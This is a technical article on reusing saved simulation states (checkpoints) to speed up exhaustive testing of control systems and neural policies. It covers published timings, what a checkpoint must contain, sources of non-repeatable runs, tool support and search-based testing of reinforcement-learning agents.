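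The program stores every useful state as a checkpoint until memory is full. When another useful state is reached after that, the program finds the checkpoint, other than the initial state, that is the fewest steps from its parent in the tree. This distance is roughly the work needed to recompute the checkpoint. If the new state is further from its own parent, it replaces that checkpoint; otherwise, it is not stored. For example, a state ten steps past its parent would replace a checkpoint two steps past its parent.

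This rule is only a heuristic. If the parent is missing from memory too, recomputing the state takes longer than the rule assumes. The rule also ignores how soon a later sequence will need each state. Mancini and colleagues left that information out because storing it would take too much memory.

Other kinds of simulation involve the same choice between saving and recomputing. *Grid Checkpointing* (2026) describes programs that simulate ahead speculatively and sometimes have to return to an earlier point. With "sparse state saving", such a program takes only occasional snapshots, restores the last one before the point it needs, and simulates forward from there.

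Running the sequences in a random order requires more memory but no extra simulation. In the table above, the simulator never holds more than three checkpoints. Suppose it instead runs 000, 010, 100 and 110 first and the other four sequences afterwards. The total is still 14 steps, but after the first four sequences every node has a later use, so the algorithm holds all seven. The omission bound needs a random order, so a tester who wants that bound has to accept the extra memory use.

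### What the theorems guarantee

The group proved that if the real simulator behaves like the formal one, a campaign that jumps between saved states will not skip a sequence or end in a state that no uninterrupted run would reach.

The basic theorem is that, in an executable campaign, replaying any state's record from the initial state leads to exactly that state. The proof proceeds one command at a time. Store, free and output leave the current state and its record unchanged. Load restores a state and a record that matched when the simulator saved them. Run advances the state and extends the record with the same input, so they still match, because simulating in two parts gives the same result as simulating without a break.

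In 2015, Mancini and colleagues proved that every campaign corresponds to a set of ordinary simulations, and vice versa. Their pole-and-cart example takes 15 runs with a saved state and 18 without one, and both versions pass through the same 15 transitions.

The 2023 paper proves two results about the algorithm. First, each campaign covers exactly the sequences in its slice, in the chosen order, as long as the simulator's memory can hold the initial state. Beyond that, too little memory makes the campaign take longer but doesn't reduce its coverage. Second, if the memory is large enough, no other campaign for that slice is shorter. The 2013 paper links the campaigns to the verdict, which is FAIL exactly when the monitor on at least one of the simulators outputs 1.

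"Shorter" refers to simulated time, so the shortest campaign may not be the fastest.

The proofs don't depend on how the controller computes its actions, so they also hold for a neural network. But they assume that load restores the complete state, including any internal state of the network.

### The 2013 timings

For the 4,023,955 fuel-control sequences, Mancini and colleagues compared campaigns that could store 100,000 states as checkpoints with campaigns that could store only the initial state. Each state took up about 150 kilobytes, so storing 100,000 of them needed about 15 gigabytes of disk space. On 64 simulators, the run took 3 days and 9 hours with checkpoints and 12 days and 23 hours without them, a speed-up of 3.8. On 32 simulators, the times were about 7 and 26 days. With 8 or 16 simulators, the team stopped the runs without checkpoints after 50 days. Preparing the campaigns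 for 64 simulators took about a minute.

The speed-up looks small given that, with 64 slices, loading checkpoints skipped 92.47% of the simulation steps. If time were proportional to steps, the campaign would have run about 13 times faster. The paper does not discuss the difference, so the explanation below is inferred from its published counts.

The 92.47% appears to describe only the first of the 64 slices, although the paper calls it an average. The published figure rises from 79.42% with two slices to 92.47% with 64. An average over the whole list could not rise, because splitting the list can only reduce the openings that sequences share. Counting steps under the rules inferred earlier (at most three faults, each with a repair one second later) gives 79.4%, 86.5% and 92.5% for the first of 2, 8 and 64 slices, which matches the published figures. In dictionary order, the first of 64 slices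 contains sequences with no fault in the first 72 seconds, so they share unusually long openings.

By the same calculation, checkpoints reduce the total for the whole list from 402,395,500 steps to 102,982,105, a 74% reduction.

The limit of three faults keeps this saving far below the 75-fold saving for unrestricted sequences. After its third fault, a sequence has no choices left, so it shares the rest of its simulation with no other sequence. Three faults divide a run of 100 steps into four parts of equal average length, so this last part takes about 25 steps on average. With at most k faults in a long run, the saving is roughly (k + 1)-fold, so allowing a fourth fault would raise it only from about fourfold to about fivefold.

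The close match between 3.9 and 3.8 is partly luck, because the published times are those of the slowest simulator and the amount of sharing differs between slices. In the last slice, where the faults come early, the speed-up calculated from step counts alone would be only about 2.7.

The fixed overhead of each command also matters. In the pattern that fits the published counts, a sequence with three faults takes eight commands without checkpoints: one load, one run for the quiet opening, and two runs for each fault and its repair. With checkpoints, it takes four on average: one load, two and a third runs, a third of a store, and a third of a free. Checkpoints therefore cut the number of runs by a factor of three but only halve the number of commands.

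Nazaria later timed commands on the same engine model. A run of up to 0.4 simulated seconds took about 0.39 seconds of computer time, and each further simulated second added only 0.02. Injecting a disturbance was a separate command in these tests and took another 0.5 to 0.6 seconds. At these rates, a run of one simulated second takes 0.40 seconds and a run of 97 takes only 2.3, so shortening a long run saves little time. Even in the first slice, skipping 92% of the steps would give a speed-up of about 3.7, not counting the time for storing and loading. The machine was different, so these timings show that fixed overhead can limit the speed-up, but not how much it did in 2013.

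A learned controller could shift this balance, because evaluating a large network at every step makes the steps take longer relative to the commands. The speed-up would then move closer to the ratio of steps.

### Three larger models

In 2023, Mancini and colleagues applied the newer algorithm to three models: the fuel controller, with more sequences than in 2013; the lunar module autopilot; and a buck converter, a circuit that reduces a laptop battery's voltage to the few volts a processor needs. The table gives their figures for complete sets of sequences divided among 65,536 processor cores.

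| Model | Sequences | Days without checkpoints | Days with checkpoints | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buck converter | 49,971,109 | 397 | 68 | 5.8 |
| Lunar module autopilot | 107,535,209 | 522 | 66 | 7.9 |
| Fuel controller | 195,869,671 | 695 | 110 | 6.3 |

With fewer, larger slices, the speed-up reached 8.7 for the autopilot and 7.3 for the fuel controller. The fuel controller's speed-up is larger than in 2013, probably because the new rules require a fault every 15 to 20 steps. Sequences therefore keep branching until late in the run, so less of each one is unshared.

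The team estimated how long these campaigns would take without running them in full. They executed 100,000 random commands for each model, measured the average time for each kind of command, and added up these averages over every campaign. Nazaria's work gives some reason to trust this kind of estimate. He used a ten-minute test campaign of about 100 commands to predict that slices of an autopilot campaign would take about 99 hours on average, and they took 96.

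The numbers of days are nevertheless hard to believe. The 2023 paper gives an average of about 40 seconds to simulate one fuel-control sequence. Each of the 65,536 cores has about 2,989 sequences, which would take 33 hours without checkpoints, not the reported 695 days. The figures for the other two models are off by a similar factor, roughly 500. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but an error in the units or a common factor seems likely. The speed-ups are more trustworthy than the days because they are ratios, so such an error would cancel out.

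Checkpoints for these models were small, at most a few dozen kilobytes each. The fuel controller on 1,024 cores needed the most memory, with up to 156,115 checkpoints per simulator, or less than 8 gigabytes, for the shortest campaign. Using less memory still preserved most of the speed-up. On 65,536 cores, the fuel controller's speed-up fell from 6.3 to 5.2 with half as many checkpoints and to 4.1 with a quarter.

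Sharing also helps when a tester simulates only a sample of the sequences. For a random quarter of the fuel-control sequences, the speed-up on 65,536 cores was 4.5, which is lower than for the full set because fewer sequences share each opening.

### When saving is slow

A simulator with a large state may take much longer to store and load it. To estimate the effect, Mancini and colleagues recalculated their results as if storing and loading took 10, 50 and 100 times as long, with the simulation speed unchanged.

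| Model | 10 times as slow | 50 times as slow | 100 times as slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck converter | 2.2–2.4 | 1.0–1.3 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Lunar module autopilot | 4.3–6.0 | 2.5–3.2 | 1.6–2.4 |
| Fuel controller | 3.7–5.5 | 2.5–3.1 | 1.7–2.3 |

When checkpoints take 100 times as long as they originally did, they no longer help the buck converter and can make its campaign slightly slower than separate runs. This can happen because the algorithm stores every useful state while it has room, even if recomputing the state would be faster. A tester with slow checkpoints could store only states that save many steps.

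Many neural policies steer from camera images. Saving the state of simulators that render these images is a concern because they usually keep part of their data in GPU memory. *CRIUgpu* (2025) describes a tool that saves whole running programs, including GPU memory, and reports that checkpoints take longer as programs use more of this memory. The tool was tested on language-model training and scientific computing, not on driving or robot simulators, so the results suggest that checkpoints of these simulators would also take longer with more GPU memory in use, but not how much longer.

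Rendering also makes each simulation step slower, which makes skipping steps more valuable. The 2023 paper notes that most of the speed-up remains if a model with a larger state is proportionally slower to simulate. The speed-up could shrink if the state grows much faster than the time per step.

On average, a sequence in the 2013 list skips 74 steps and requires one load and a third of a store. If storing and loading take equally long and other fixed overhead is ignored, checkpoints save time as long as each operation takes less time than simulating about 56 steps. By this rough estimate, if a simulator needs one second to render and simulate a step, each store or load could take up to about 56 seconds before separate runs became faster.

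Many checkpoints should be much smaller than that, because they may not need to include images. If an image depends only on the positions of objects, the lighting and the camera, the simulator can render it again after loading the checkpoint. Genesis World's checkpoints, for example, contain the values that the physics solvers update, such as joint positions and velocities. A tester should measure how long it takes to store, load and run states on the actual simulator before deciding how many to save.

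## What a checkpoint must contain when the controller is learned

The verdict of a resumed run is valid only if the run continues as it would have without the interruption. If the checkpoint omits any state that affects the rest of the run, the resumed run joins parts of two different histories, and its verdict may be wrong for every real sequence. The risk is greater with a learned controller because the network often runs in a separate program, whose memory the simulator's save function does not save.

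### A false PASS

Suppose a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, balances the pole on the cart. Disturbance 1 blanks out the angle sensor for one step. The network can keep the pole up through one blackout, but the blackout changes its memory. If a second blackout occurs in the same run, the network pushes the wrong way and the pole falls within that step. With three steps, four of the eight sequences contain at least two blackouts (011, 101, 110 and 111), so the correct answer is FAIL.

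Now suppose that the tester runs the eight sequences in dictionary order, with checkpoints that save the state of the cart and pole but not the network's memory, which resets to zero after each load. To test 101, the simulator loads the state after 10 and applies a blackout. The reset memory has no record of the first blackout, so the pole stays up. The other three sequences that should fail also pass, because in this order each resumed part has only one blackout, at its start. The campaign therefore returns PASS. With ten steps, 1,013 of the 1,024 sequences should fail, but all 1,024 pass.

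A random order would probably have exposed the error, since the first sequence runs from the beginning without a load. With ten steps, it would fail with 99% probability.

If loading leaves the previous run's memory in place, this example produces a false FAIL instead of a false PASS. The run of 001 leaves the trace of one blackout in memory, the run of 010 adds another, and the pole falls although 010 contains only one. The tester can catch this false FAIL by rerunning the counterexample from the start, but can't catch a false PASS this way because it provides no counterexample.

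### The full list

A checkpoint must contain everything that can change during a run and affect a later step, unless the simulator can recompute it from the rest. Mancini and colleagues write the state of the cart system as a pair (z, w), where z is the state of the control software and w holds the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A recurrent network's memory belongs in z, but its weights do not if the network has stopped learning.

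The plant's state can include more than positions and velocities. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used to train robot policies, the masses of bodies are part of the model description, so the functions for saving and loading states don't save or restore them. This is harmless for the cart because every disturbance entry sets its mass again. But if a disturbance changed the mass for the rest of a run, the change would carry over into the next run unless the tester restored the mass separately.

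The numerical solver also has state. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, the solver that computes contact forces starts its search from the previous step's accelerations. A different starting point has a negligible effect on one step, but in many physical systems small differences grow exponentially. If a difference of 10⁻⁷ doubles every half second, it reaches 0.1 after ten seconds.

A checkpoint must also contain signals in transit between components. If a sensor reports with a 0.2-second delay, the readings from the last 0.2 seconds exist only in a buffer, and the controller will receive them after the checkpoint. Events the simulator has scheduled but not yet carried out, such as the repair of a failed sensor, belong in the checkpoint for the same reason.

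A checkpoint must contain the monitor's timers as well as its output. Under the fuel-control requirement, a variable must not stay at 0 for more than one second. If the variable has been at 0 for 0.7 seconds when the simulator saves the state and stays there for another 0.7 seconds after loading, it violates the requirement, but a monitor whose timer restarts on loading measures only 0.7 seconds. In Simulink, a tester can avoid this by building the monitor as a state chart within the model. A saved state then includes the chart's active states, local data and persistent variables, according to MathWorks' *Use Operating Points to Specify Initial State of Simulation*.

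A checkpoint must contain the current state of each random-number generator, not just its seed. If a generator of sensor noise has produced 300 numbers before the checkpoint, the resumed run must continue with the 301st, but setting the seed again would restart the sequence from the first.

A feedforward network computes each action from the current observation alone, so it has no memory to save. But the program around it may have some, because some policies receive the last few camera images together, and others produce several actions at once and carry them out one by one. The robot policies in *SimPT* produce 50 actions at a time. SimPT's snapshots hold the simulator's state, the progress monitor's active stages and the step number. They hold nothing from the policy, and don't need to, because a conventional program takes over after a restore. If the policy had to resume in the middle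 of a batch, the snapshot would also need the remaining actions.

The simulation may also contain other agents with memories. In a traffic simulation where neural networks drive all the cars, leaving a neighbouring car's memory out of the checkpoint can change whether that car yields after the simulation is restored.

### CounterPlay

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a training method for driving policies, saves most of this list. It starts from a recurrent network that learned to drive by controlling all the cars in a simulator. When a car fails to reach its goal, the method returns to an earlier moment and reruns the same network in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. Every five decisions, or half a second, it saves the simulator's state along with each agent's recurrent memory and "reward condition", the input that sets the agent's driving style.

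The network samples its actions at random, so two attempts from the same checkpoint could differ by luck alone. To prevent this, CounterPlay draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each agent at each step and reuses it in every attempt. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per action, each as long as the action's probability, and the agent takes the action whose segment contains u. If braking, holding speed and accelerating have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, an agent with u = 0.4 holds its speed. If the probability of braking has risen to 0.45 in another attempt, the agent brakes with the same u.

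Tying each random draw to an agent and a step also keeps the other cars' draws the same when the simulator removes cars that collide. If all cars drew from one stream, a removal would shift every later draw.

After finding a successful attempt, the method restores the state and repeats the attempt with new random numbers. Of the selected attempts, 88% passed this check. A passing run of a policy that samples its actions may therefore be weak evidence about the next run, even with the same disturbances and a complete checkpoint. CounterPlay is designed for training and returns only to states before failures, so it does not test exhaustively. But it shows that complete checkpoints of learned agents are practical in a fast simulator.

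### Why a run may not repeat

The definition of the test problem requires a deterministic system. Learned controllers can violate this requirement in three ways.

The first is arithmetic, because computers round after each addition and the result can depend on the order. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel units, and TorchSim's *Reproducibility*, written for simulations of molecules, warns that the order may change between runs. The order may also depend on how many observations the processor handles together, which can vary when many simulators share one network. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but if two actions are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the policy chooses, and the runs then diverge immediately.

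The usual remedy is to switch on the software's deterministic algorithms, which are often slower, and to keep the number of observations per batch fixed. The tester also has to use the same software versions throughout a campaign. According to Gymnasium, MuJoCo's exact behaviour changes slightly between versions because of the order of floating-point operations, so a seed alone doesn't guarantee the same run.

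Timing can also make runs differ. A driving system may consist of separate programs for perception, planning and control, which exchange messages while the simulator keeps running. If the computer is busy, a message arrives later and the car brakes later. Synchronous stepping prevents this by making the simulator wait at each step until every program has responded. This takes longer and can hide a fault, because a real car keeps moving while it waits for a slow network. To test the effect of late responses, the tester has to add delays to the disturbance model.

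The remaining source is a policy that samples its actions. Here the tester has several options, all with a price:

- Always take the most probable action. CounterPlay's final evaluation does this for the tested car. A PASS then covers the controller only if it also works this way in use.
- Fix the seed. The run becomes repeatable, but a PASS covers only one stream of random numbers.
- Treat the draw as a disturbance. This is the only one of the three that covers every possible action, but with just three actions per decision, an episode of 91 decisions, the length in CounterPlay, has 3⁹¹ or about 10⁴³ combinations.

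As a compromise, the disturbance model can include a choice among a few seeds at the start of each run. Three seeds only triple the number of sequences, though the PASS then covers just those three streams.

### What present tools can save

Simulink, which the Rome group used in most of its experiments, saves a simulation's state as an operating point. This includes the states of all blocks, even hidden ones, and of the solver and the execution engine. MathWorks' *Speed Up Simulation Workflows by Using Model Operating Points* states that a resumed simulation exactly matches an uninterrupted one, but lists many exceptions. The saved information may be wrong for a block that calls custom C code with static variables, which keep their values between calls. A recurrent network converted to C and connected to the model could easily keep its memory in such variables. Code that Simulink generates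 from a model cannot save or load operating points.

The tester also cannot confirm that an operating point is complete just by reading it, because the list of states that users can inspect leaves out hidden blocks and some others (MathWorks, *Simulink.op.ModelOperatingPoint*).

After retraining, the tester has to discard every checkpoint that depends on the old network. By default, Simulink rejects an operating point if the model's structure has changed, but it allows changes to tunable parameters. The results then match a simulation in which the parameters changed at the moment of the checkpoint. If the network's weights are tunable parameters, loading an old checkpoint after retraining therefore produces a run controlled by the old network before the checkpoint and the new one after it.

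The Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification* defines a model's complete state as all the values needed to continue the simulation, including solver iteration variables, parameters, inputs and delay buffers. Two flags in each model indicate whether its state can be saved and restored, and whether that state can be converted for storage in a file. In *Generating an FMU that supports getting and setting states* (2017), OpenModelica user dseltzer found both flags set to false in an exported model. Even with full support, the interface's functions save only one model at a time, so a simulation that connects several models has to save each of them, along with the network and anything else that runs outside them.

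MuJoCo lets the user choose how much to save. The "physics state" contains positions, velocities, actuator states and the buffers for delayed signals. The larger "integration state" adds the time, the user's inputs and the solver's starting point. Two simulations with the same integration state produce identical results for the same model, except when MuJoCo saves time by not recomputing bodies at rest. An ordinary restore wakes these bodies, so an exact restore requires a copy of the simulator's entire working data.

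The integration state does not include the policy's memory, but it does include a block of user data that MuJoCo never uses or modifies. A tester can copy a small recurrent memory into this block before each save and back into the network after each load, so that the memory is saved and restored with the simulation state.

Genesis World can save the simulation state at two levels. A snapshot holds mainly positions and velocities, and restoring it resets the simulated time to zero, which would cause errors in a monitor that checks a deadline. A full checkpoint also contains the simulated time, contacts and solver caches, and a simulation restored from it matches the original bit for bit. But restoring either one restarts the sensors, so a policy that depends on delayed or filtered readings might still receive different observations.

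CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a recorder instead of a full save function. It logs the movements of cars and pedestrians so that they can be replayed. The replay helps a tester examine a failure, but the log cannot serve as a checkpoint because it doesn't contain the tested policy's internal state. The tester can either run each sequence from the start in synchronous mode, which means simulating shared opening steps again each time, or try to save the whole program from outside.

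### Saving the whole program

A process-level checkpoint copies the memory of a running program, and a container-level checkpoint copies a group of programs together with their files. Neither method requires listing every variable, because the copy includes the network's memory, provided that the network runs inside the container.

*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses container checkpoints to train language-model agents that operate phone apps and websites. The agent runs outside the container, so each checkpoint also includes the interaction history the agent sees. Restoring a state took 2.97 seconds in one test environment and 3.21 in the other, whereas repeating ten steps took 15.7 and 11.3 seconds. Restoring is therefore faster than repeating once there are two or three steps to repeat, not counting the time to save the checkpoint.

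Chai and colleagues' restores do not preserve network connections, so each copy has to open new ones. If a simulator and a controller communicate over such a connection, a message in transit could be lost, so it is safest to save a checkpoint between steps, when neither is waiting for the other. Chai and colleagues save between the agent's actions. They also compare observations and task results before and after restoring, but note that these checks do not prove that the states are equivalent or guarantee identical future execution when asynchronous events or outside services are involved. An occasional deviation may be tolerable in training, but it could cause an exhaustive campaign to miss the only failing sequence.

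### Repeatable but wrong

The result of resuming a run from a checkpoint also depends on the versions of the numerical libraries used. Rounding differences between versions are usually small, but an audit of the driving benchmark NAVSIM found a case in which they were enormous. NAVSIM takes a planned path, simulates a car following it and scores the result. The planner receives no new observations during the simulation, so this is not closed-loop testing.

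Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, ran the same scoring program with two sets of libraries, the documented set and a newer one. The program calculates the car's speed from its planned positions by solving a system of equations. For one such system, the documented libraries gave a starting speed of −491 metres per second, when the correct value was about 12.5. Across 32 scenes, the median planned path ended 19.6 metres from the start. The simulated car ended 5.13 kilometres away with the documented libraries and 19.7 metres away with the newer ones.

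Such a car leaves the road, so it should score close to zero. But NAVSIM doesn't penalize an agent for breaking certain rules if the recorded human driver also broke them, and the same faulty calculation had also put the human's car off the road. The agent's violations were therefore counted as passes. The table shows the scores, out of 100, on 450 scenes.

| Driver | Documented libraries | Newer libraries |
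|---|---|---|
| Drives straight on and ignores all traffic | 81.8 | 12.5 |
| Recorded human | 78.8 | 98.8 |
| LTFV6, a learned planner | 75.7 | 81.2 |
| PDM-Closed, a conventional planner | 75.5 | 87.6 |

The blind driver also came last when only the method for solving the equations was replaced and the documented libraries were kept. The audit covers one type of processor and one set-up, and it could not establish how many published scores the fault had affected.

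If a campaign runs on many machines, they should therefore all have identical libraries, and the tester should record the library versions with the verdict. Checking repeatability alone would not have revealed the fault. When the team repeated the scoring of another driver that ignored traffic, using the documented libraries, every score was identical. The tester also has to check that the simulated motion is physically possible, for example by setting limits on speed and acceleration.

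### Testing the checkpoints

A common check is to load a state, read it back and compare it with what was saved, as ubi-coro's *Restoring the MuJoCo State* demonstrates. This confirms that the saved values arrived, but it cannot detect a value that was never saved. A better test compares whole runs:

1. Run a disturbance sequence from start to finish without saving, and record the plant's state, the observations, the actions, the network's memory and the monitor's output at every step.
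2. Run it again in the same way. If the two records differ, the system is not repeatable, and the tester has to fix that first.
3. Run it a third time. At each step, save the state, simulate a few steps with different disturbances, load the saved state and continue with the original sequence.
4. Compare the third record with the first. The earliest difference shows where to look for the missing value.

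The detour in the third run is essential. If the tester loads a state immediately after saving it, any network memory left out of the checkpoint still has the right value, so the omission goes unnoticed. Loading the state into a newly started program is a stricter test, and it is necessary if the campaign moves checkpoints between machines.

The test sequences should include several disturbances and, if possible, moments when signals are delayed, objects touch and the monitor's timers are running. In the example with the blackouts, the sequence 000 would reveal nothing, because the memory stays at zero throughout.

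The comparison should be exact if the tool guarantees exact restoration. If it doesn't, the tester has to allow a tolerance and should then check whether the differences grow during the run.

These checks take far fewer simulation steps than a campaign. For 20 sequences of 100 steps, with detours of five steps, the three runs take 16,000 steps in total, whereas the 2013 fuel-control campaign needed about 103 million even with checkpoints. The tester can also keep checking during the campaign by rerunning randomly chosen sequences from the start. If 300 are rerun and all match their resumed versions, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all sequences differ when resumed.

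## Exhaustive search applied to neural policies

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that exhaustively testing these agents is impossible because the state space is huge, the network is a black box, and each test takes a lot of computing time. The agents are neural policies that learn by trial and error in a simulator that rewards good results. The claim is right for unbounded testing. When testing is bounded, the first two reasons no longer apply, because the tester counts disturbance sequences instead of states and can run a network without understanding it. Computing time is still a limit, but it depends on how many sequences there are and how long each one takes.

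Exhaustive search of a small plant can require only a modest amount of simulation. Zolfagharian and colleagues use up to 6,941 runs to test a network on Cart Pole, or about 860,000 steps at the trained network's average of 124 steps per run. For the cart with three possible weights and ten quanta, each lasting ten of the network's steps, running all 59,049 sequences with checkpoints takes 88,572 quanta, or 885,720 steps. With about the same amount of simulation, the tester would get a definite answer for that disturbance model and one starting state.

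The paper's tool, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm instead of exhaustive search. It combines pieces of earlier runs into new ones and keeps those that look likely to fail. A run fails if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, but a fallen pole doesn't count as a failure. With a budget of 6,941 runs, STARLA found 2,861 failing runs on average and random testing found 2,291. The network therefore failed in about a third of random runs, and failures that common can be found without exhaustive search. Exhaustive search is worth the computation when failures are rare or when the tester wants to show that there are none within the bounds, but this experiment provides little evidence about either case.

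### Only the environment branches

A deterministic policy without memory always takes the same action in the same state, so once it is trained, the tester doesn't have to try different actions. Suppose a controller pushes the cart left or right once per quantum. Finding a good way to control the cart requires trying two pushes and three weights in each quantum, which makes 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 combinations over ten quanta. A trained network determines the push, so the tester only has to vary the weights, which leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. With A actions and h decisions, fixing the policy reduces the number of combinations by a factor of Aʰ.

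The same holds for a recurrent network, as long as its memory counts as part of the state. The network's size affects how long each query takes but not how many sequences there are. Methods that reason about the network's equations are more sensitive to size, although they can cover continuous sets of states and disturbances, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does over a fixed number of steps. (Such methods often start with simulation anyway: in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), random sampling finds most failing runs.)

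### Building only the states a policy reaches

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use this economy in small games with finitely many states. They build a graph of states instead of a list of sequences:

1. Start from the initial state and ask the network how likely it is to choose each action.
2. Add every state that can follow an action whose probability is above zero.
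3. Do the same for each new state until no more appear.
4. Combine the network's probabilities with the game's.

In the last step, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · π(a | s), summed over the actions a

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses a, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a then leads to s′. If the network chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to square B with probability 0.2, this adds 0.06 to the probability of moving to B. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then calculates the probability of an event such as a collision. Unlike bounded exhaustive testing, the method needs an explicit model of the plant with its probabilities, but it needs no horizon.

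Gross and Spieker tested their method on three games. In Freeway a chicken crosses a road, in Crazy Climber a climber dodges falling objects, and in Avoidance an agent evades two moving obstacles on a grid. The table compares their method, which allows every action the network might sample, with an older one that follows only the most probable action. The last column ignores the network and gives the highest probability that any choice of actions could produce.

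| Event | Most probable action only | Sampled actions | No network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496 states) | 1.0 (496 states) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states) | 0.84 (15,625 states) | 1.0 (15,625 states) |

The Crazy Climber policy never collides if it always takes its most probable action, but is certain to collide eventually if it samples its actions. The second result can be true even if collisions are rare, because it has no time limit. A climber with a one-in-a-thousand chance of colliding on each stretch of wall would get through 100 stretches about 90% of the time, but would eventually collide with probability 1. A finite horizon would have shown how fast the risk builds up.

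The 0.0 would mislead anyone who uses the sampling policy. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alters the policy in the same way to make its tests repeatable, so its results describe the altered policy.

How much smaller the graph is than the whole game depends on whether the network is deterministic. It is 4 to 25 times smaller when the network chooses one action per state, but the same size when the network samples its actions. Gross and Spieker write that the game without a network has more states than their method builds, but their figures for sampled actions are equal. The likely reason is that a sampling network usually gives every action a nonzero probability, so the graph must include them all. A tester could ignore very improbable actions and add their probability to the margin of error. If the ignored actions have a combined probability of at most one in a million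 at each step, this adds at most one in ten thousand over 100 steps.

Querying the network is also the slowest step. Building and checking the Crazy Climber graph took 1,313 seconds with the sampling network, or about 32 milliseconds per state, compared with 0.4 seconds without a network.

The method works only when the policy has no memory and the states and actions are discrete. A tester could add a recurrent network's memory to the state, but that memory consists of real numbers that may never repeat exactly, so the graph might keep growing.

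Later work has taken up the approach. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also uses Storm to check the system that results from fixing a trained policy. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) sets out a test plan for a small vehicle with a learned controller, consisting of 500 random trials, another 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from an obstacle, and a model check of a simplified state space. If all 500 random trials passed, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of such trials would fail. The model check has no sampling error, but it applies only to the simplified model of the vehicle.

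### Finding the edge of danger

A tester can also look for situations in which a policy must act correctly to survive. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) did this for the video game Super Mario Bros. in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*. They begin with a depth-first search that plays the game without the network. The search tries an action, continues from the resulting state and backs up whenever Mario dies. It stops when it reaches the goal, and the successful path becomes the reference run. A boundary state is a state on this path where the search also tried an action after which every continuation ended in Mario's death.

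The team then moved Mario along the reference run to each boundary state and let the network play from there for 40 steps, repeating each test ten times. The network with the largest set of actions failed in about 38% of these tests, and a network with only two actions failed in 10%. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a cluster.

Tests that started slightly before or after the boundary states exposed failures that the original tests had missed. Another set of tests tried every sequence of k actions just before the network took over. With A available actions, that makes Aᵏ tests per boundary state.

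The search as a whole is not exhaustive because it stops at the first solution, so it can miss dangers elsewhere in the level. It also chooses the route to each boundary state, which the network might never reach by itself. A failure from such a state reveals a weakness, but it isn't a counterexample, because the network did not steer itself there under a permitted disturbance sequence.

Random events are another source of gaps. Tappler and colleagues repeat each action often enough to see its possible results. To see a result of probability p with confidence c, they need

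log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions, which is 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 0.9. They describe this as 90% confidence of visiting any reachable state, but the formula covers only one result of one action. If a search has to catch 100 independent results of this kind, 22 repetitions for each give it only about a 0.003% chance of catching them all. A tester who can set the random events as disturbances needs one run for each result and misses none.

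### The smallest sensor error that causes a failure

Sensor errors are hard to enumerate because they can have any size. But if a network has no memory and chooses among only a few actions, a wrong reading affects the plant only when it changes the action. A search can therefore branch over the actions and calculate the smallest error that would make the network choose each one.

Researchers have built such a search around a neural network verifier, a program that can prove whether any sensor error up to a given size would make the policy choose a given action. The search finds the smallest such error, to within 0.01% of the sensor's range, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. It then builds a tree of states and labels each branch with the smallest error that produces its action. The error a path requires is the largest on any of its branches, and the search always extends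 the path that requires the smallest error.

The first unsafe path the search completes must then be the one that requires the smallest error, because the search would have extended any path requiring less before it. So for a given starting state and horizon, no sequence of smaller errors can cause a failure, up to the precision of the halving. A finite tree thus covers infinitely many error sequences. With two possible pushes and 15 steps, the cart's tree has at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 complete paths.

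The search can also run backwards from an unsafe state to a safe one if the model of the plant can run in reverse. This suits aircraft collision avoidance because there are far fewer collision states than possible starting states. In that task, the smallest error that led to a collision was 0.63% of the sensor's range. The researchers also tested Cart Pole, a lunar lander and an aircraft joining a formation. Their summary reports errors under 1% of the range for all four systems, but their detailed result for the formation task is 7.1%.

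On Cart Pole, the researchers compared the search with three methods that look for harmful errors without any guarantee. In cases where the exact minimum harmful error was 1.6%, an adversary trained to mislead the network first succeeded at 1.65%, and two simpler methods at 13.2% and 14.7%. Relying on the simpler methods would have made the network seem about eight times as tolerant of sensor errors as it was.

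The harmful errors also had to persist. None of the unsafe paths had an error at only one step, and most of those in the collision avoidance task had errors at more than three quarters of their steps. A disturbance model with at most one wrong reading per run would have excluded them all. (A single large error could still be dangerous, because the search minimises the size of the errors and not their number.)

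The method takes much more computation as the number of actions grows. The researchers divided the formation network's continuous controls into steps, which gave it 16 actions. When they fed the same errors to the original continuous controller, the aircraft came close to each other but never collided. The minimum therefore applies to the 16-action network and may not hold for the original.

### When two runs can share an ending

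Checkpoints save work when runs share a beginning. Runs that reach the same state by different paths can also share the rest of the simulation. On a grid, for example, going left and then up leads to the same square as going up and then left.

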